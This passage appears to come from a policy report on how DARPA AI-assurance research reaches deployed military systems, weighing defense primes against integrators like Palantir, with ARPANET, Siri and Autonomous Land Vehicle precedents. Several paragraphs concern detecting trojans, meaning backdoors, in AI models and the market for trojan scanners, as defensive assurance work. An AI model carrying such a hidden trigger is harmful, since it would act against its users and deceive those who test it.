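Some performers don't own the vehicles, though. The Army owned the vehicle that HRL used in Assured Autonomy, and SABER's red-team firms supply no vehicles. An owner can also refuse a method. For example, a monitor that stops a plane needlessly costs the owner money, so the owner may not adopt one until a customer or regulator requires it.

There is little public evidence for the second premise. Collins helped BBN with a radio project, which shows that RTX's businesses work together but not that they transfer assurance methods. The clearest transfer in any of these programs went from Kitware to a government office without passing through a product unit. Internal transfers rarely leave a public record, so the premise may be truer than it looks. Anyone who relies on it to justify an award should ask the bidder for past examples.

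The third premise is out of date for a large part of military AI. Palantir, a data software company, built the Pentagon's flagship AI software, the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders plan and direct operations. Vincent reports that its use has surged across the military in 2026 and that Pentagon leaders have ordered its conversion into a program of record, which has a formal place in the budget. Stanley (2026), the head of the Pentagon's AI office, told Congress in May that the US campaign against Iran was proving the power of AI in war, and that the question was now how to extend it to more than three million users, no longer whether it worked. Heavy wartime use is good evidence of demand, but it doesn't show how often the software was wrong.

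Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude during that war (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026). The Pentagon has since made deals with other major technology firms to put AI on classified networks. An official was confident of meeting the president's six-month deadline for phasing out Anthropic's products (Obis, 2026, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*).

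The model came from an AI company and the platform from Palantir, and neither company is a defense prime. However, Palantir does the work of an integrator, because Maven combines parts that others made. A defender of integrators could fairly say that Maven supports the general argument but favors a different company. Palantir is not a lead contractor on any of the programs covered here, so there is little reason to expect the lead contractors' methods to reach Maven through Palantir.

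The quick replacement of Claude also favors shared test software, like the software MYSTIC DEPOT is meant to provide, over a method that one company builds into one product. A test result for one model may not hold for the next, so an office that changes models every few months has to repeat its tests each time.

The case that primes carry results into deployed systems is stronger for AI in vehicles and weapons, where they make much of the hardware. A drone's target recognition software may run on a Lockheed or RTX product even if a smaller company trained the model. Whether primes are the right partners therefore depends on which military AI a program aims to assure.

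### ARPANET, Siri and the Autonomous Land Vehicle

Supporters of integrators can also point to three famous DARPA projects. The strongest example is the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. In January 1969, BBN began work on the switches that would route the network's traffic, and it delivered the first to the University of California, Los Angeles, at the end of August. University researchers, many of them graduate students, wrote the rules for exchanging data between the connected computers. The work went all the way to operation, with BBN running the network's control center and a military communications agency taking control of the network in 1975.

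BBN was an independent research contractor when it won the ARPANET contract. The other finalist was Raytheon, which bought BBN forty years later. The ARPANET is a good precedent for hiring an integrator, meaning an organization that makes parts work together, but it is not evidence for hiring a weapons company.

BBN's switches sent status reports over the network, so engineers could find faults remotely. BBN could build this in because it designed the switches and had to keep them running. An assurance team that finds trojans in other people's models doesn't control what the developer does next.

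CALO was a DARPA project, led by SRI from 2003, to build an office assistant that learned from its user. More than twenty universities and companies took part. SRI spun off a company called Siri in 2007, and Apple bought it in 2010 and put the assistant on its phones the next year. The transition was impressive, but it went through a nonprofit research contractor, a start-up and a consumer electronics company, which fits Turek's point about the commercial route.

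Assurance tools may have difficulty becoming commercial products as Siri did. Phone buyers can see what an assistant does and will pay for it, while a successful trojan scanner mostly reports that nothing is wrong. Antivirus software became a large business despite this, but only after computer viruses had become a common nuisance. Reese's hope for a similar product for AI models may depend on trojans causing visible harm first.

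The Autonomous Land Vehicle is the closest match to Assured Autonomy and the least encouraging. In 1984 DARPA chose Martin Marietta, which later became part of Lockheed Martin, to build a self-driving eight-wheeled vehicle. The University of Maryland supplied early vision software, and Carnegie Mellon University worked on road following. The vehicle drove along a test road near Denver in 1985 and went faster in later demonstrations, but changes in light and shadow easily confused its vision system. Berkeley researchers found a similar weakness in Boeing's taxiing network more than thirty years later.

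DARPA ended the project in the late 1980s without fielding a vehicle. Martin Marietta had the platform, the university partners and the integration skills, but the technology was not ready and no military unit was about to buy it. The demonstrations also pushed the company to perform well on one particular road, which is a poor way to find out where a system fails. Carnegie Mellon built its own test vehicles and continued the work, and its research contributed to the self-driving cars of the following decades.
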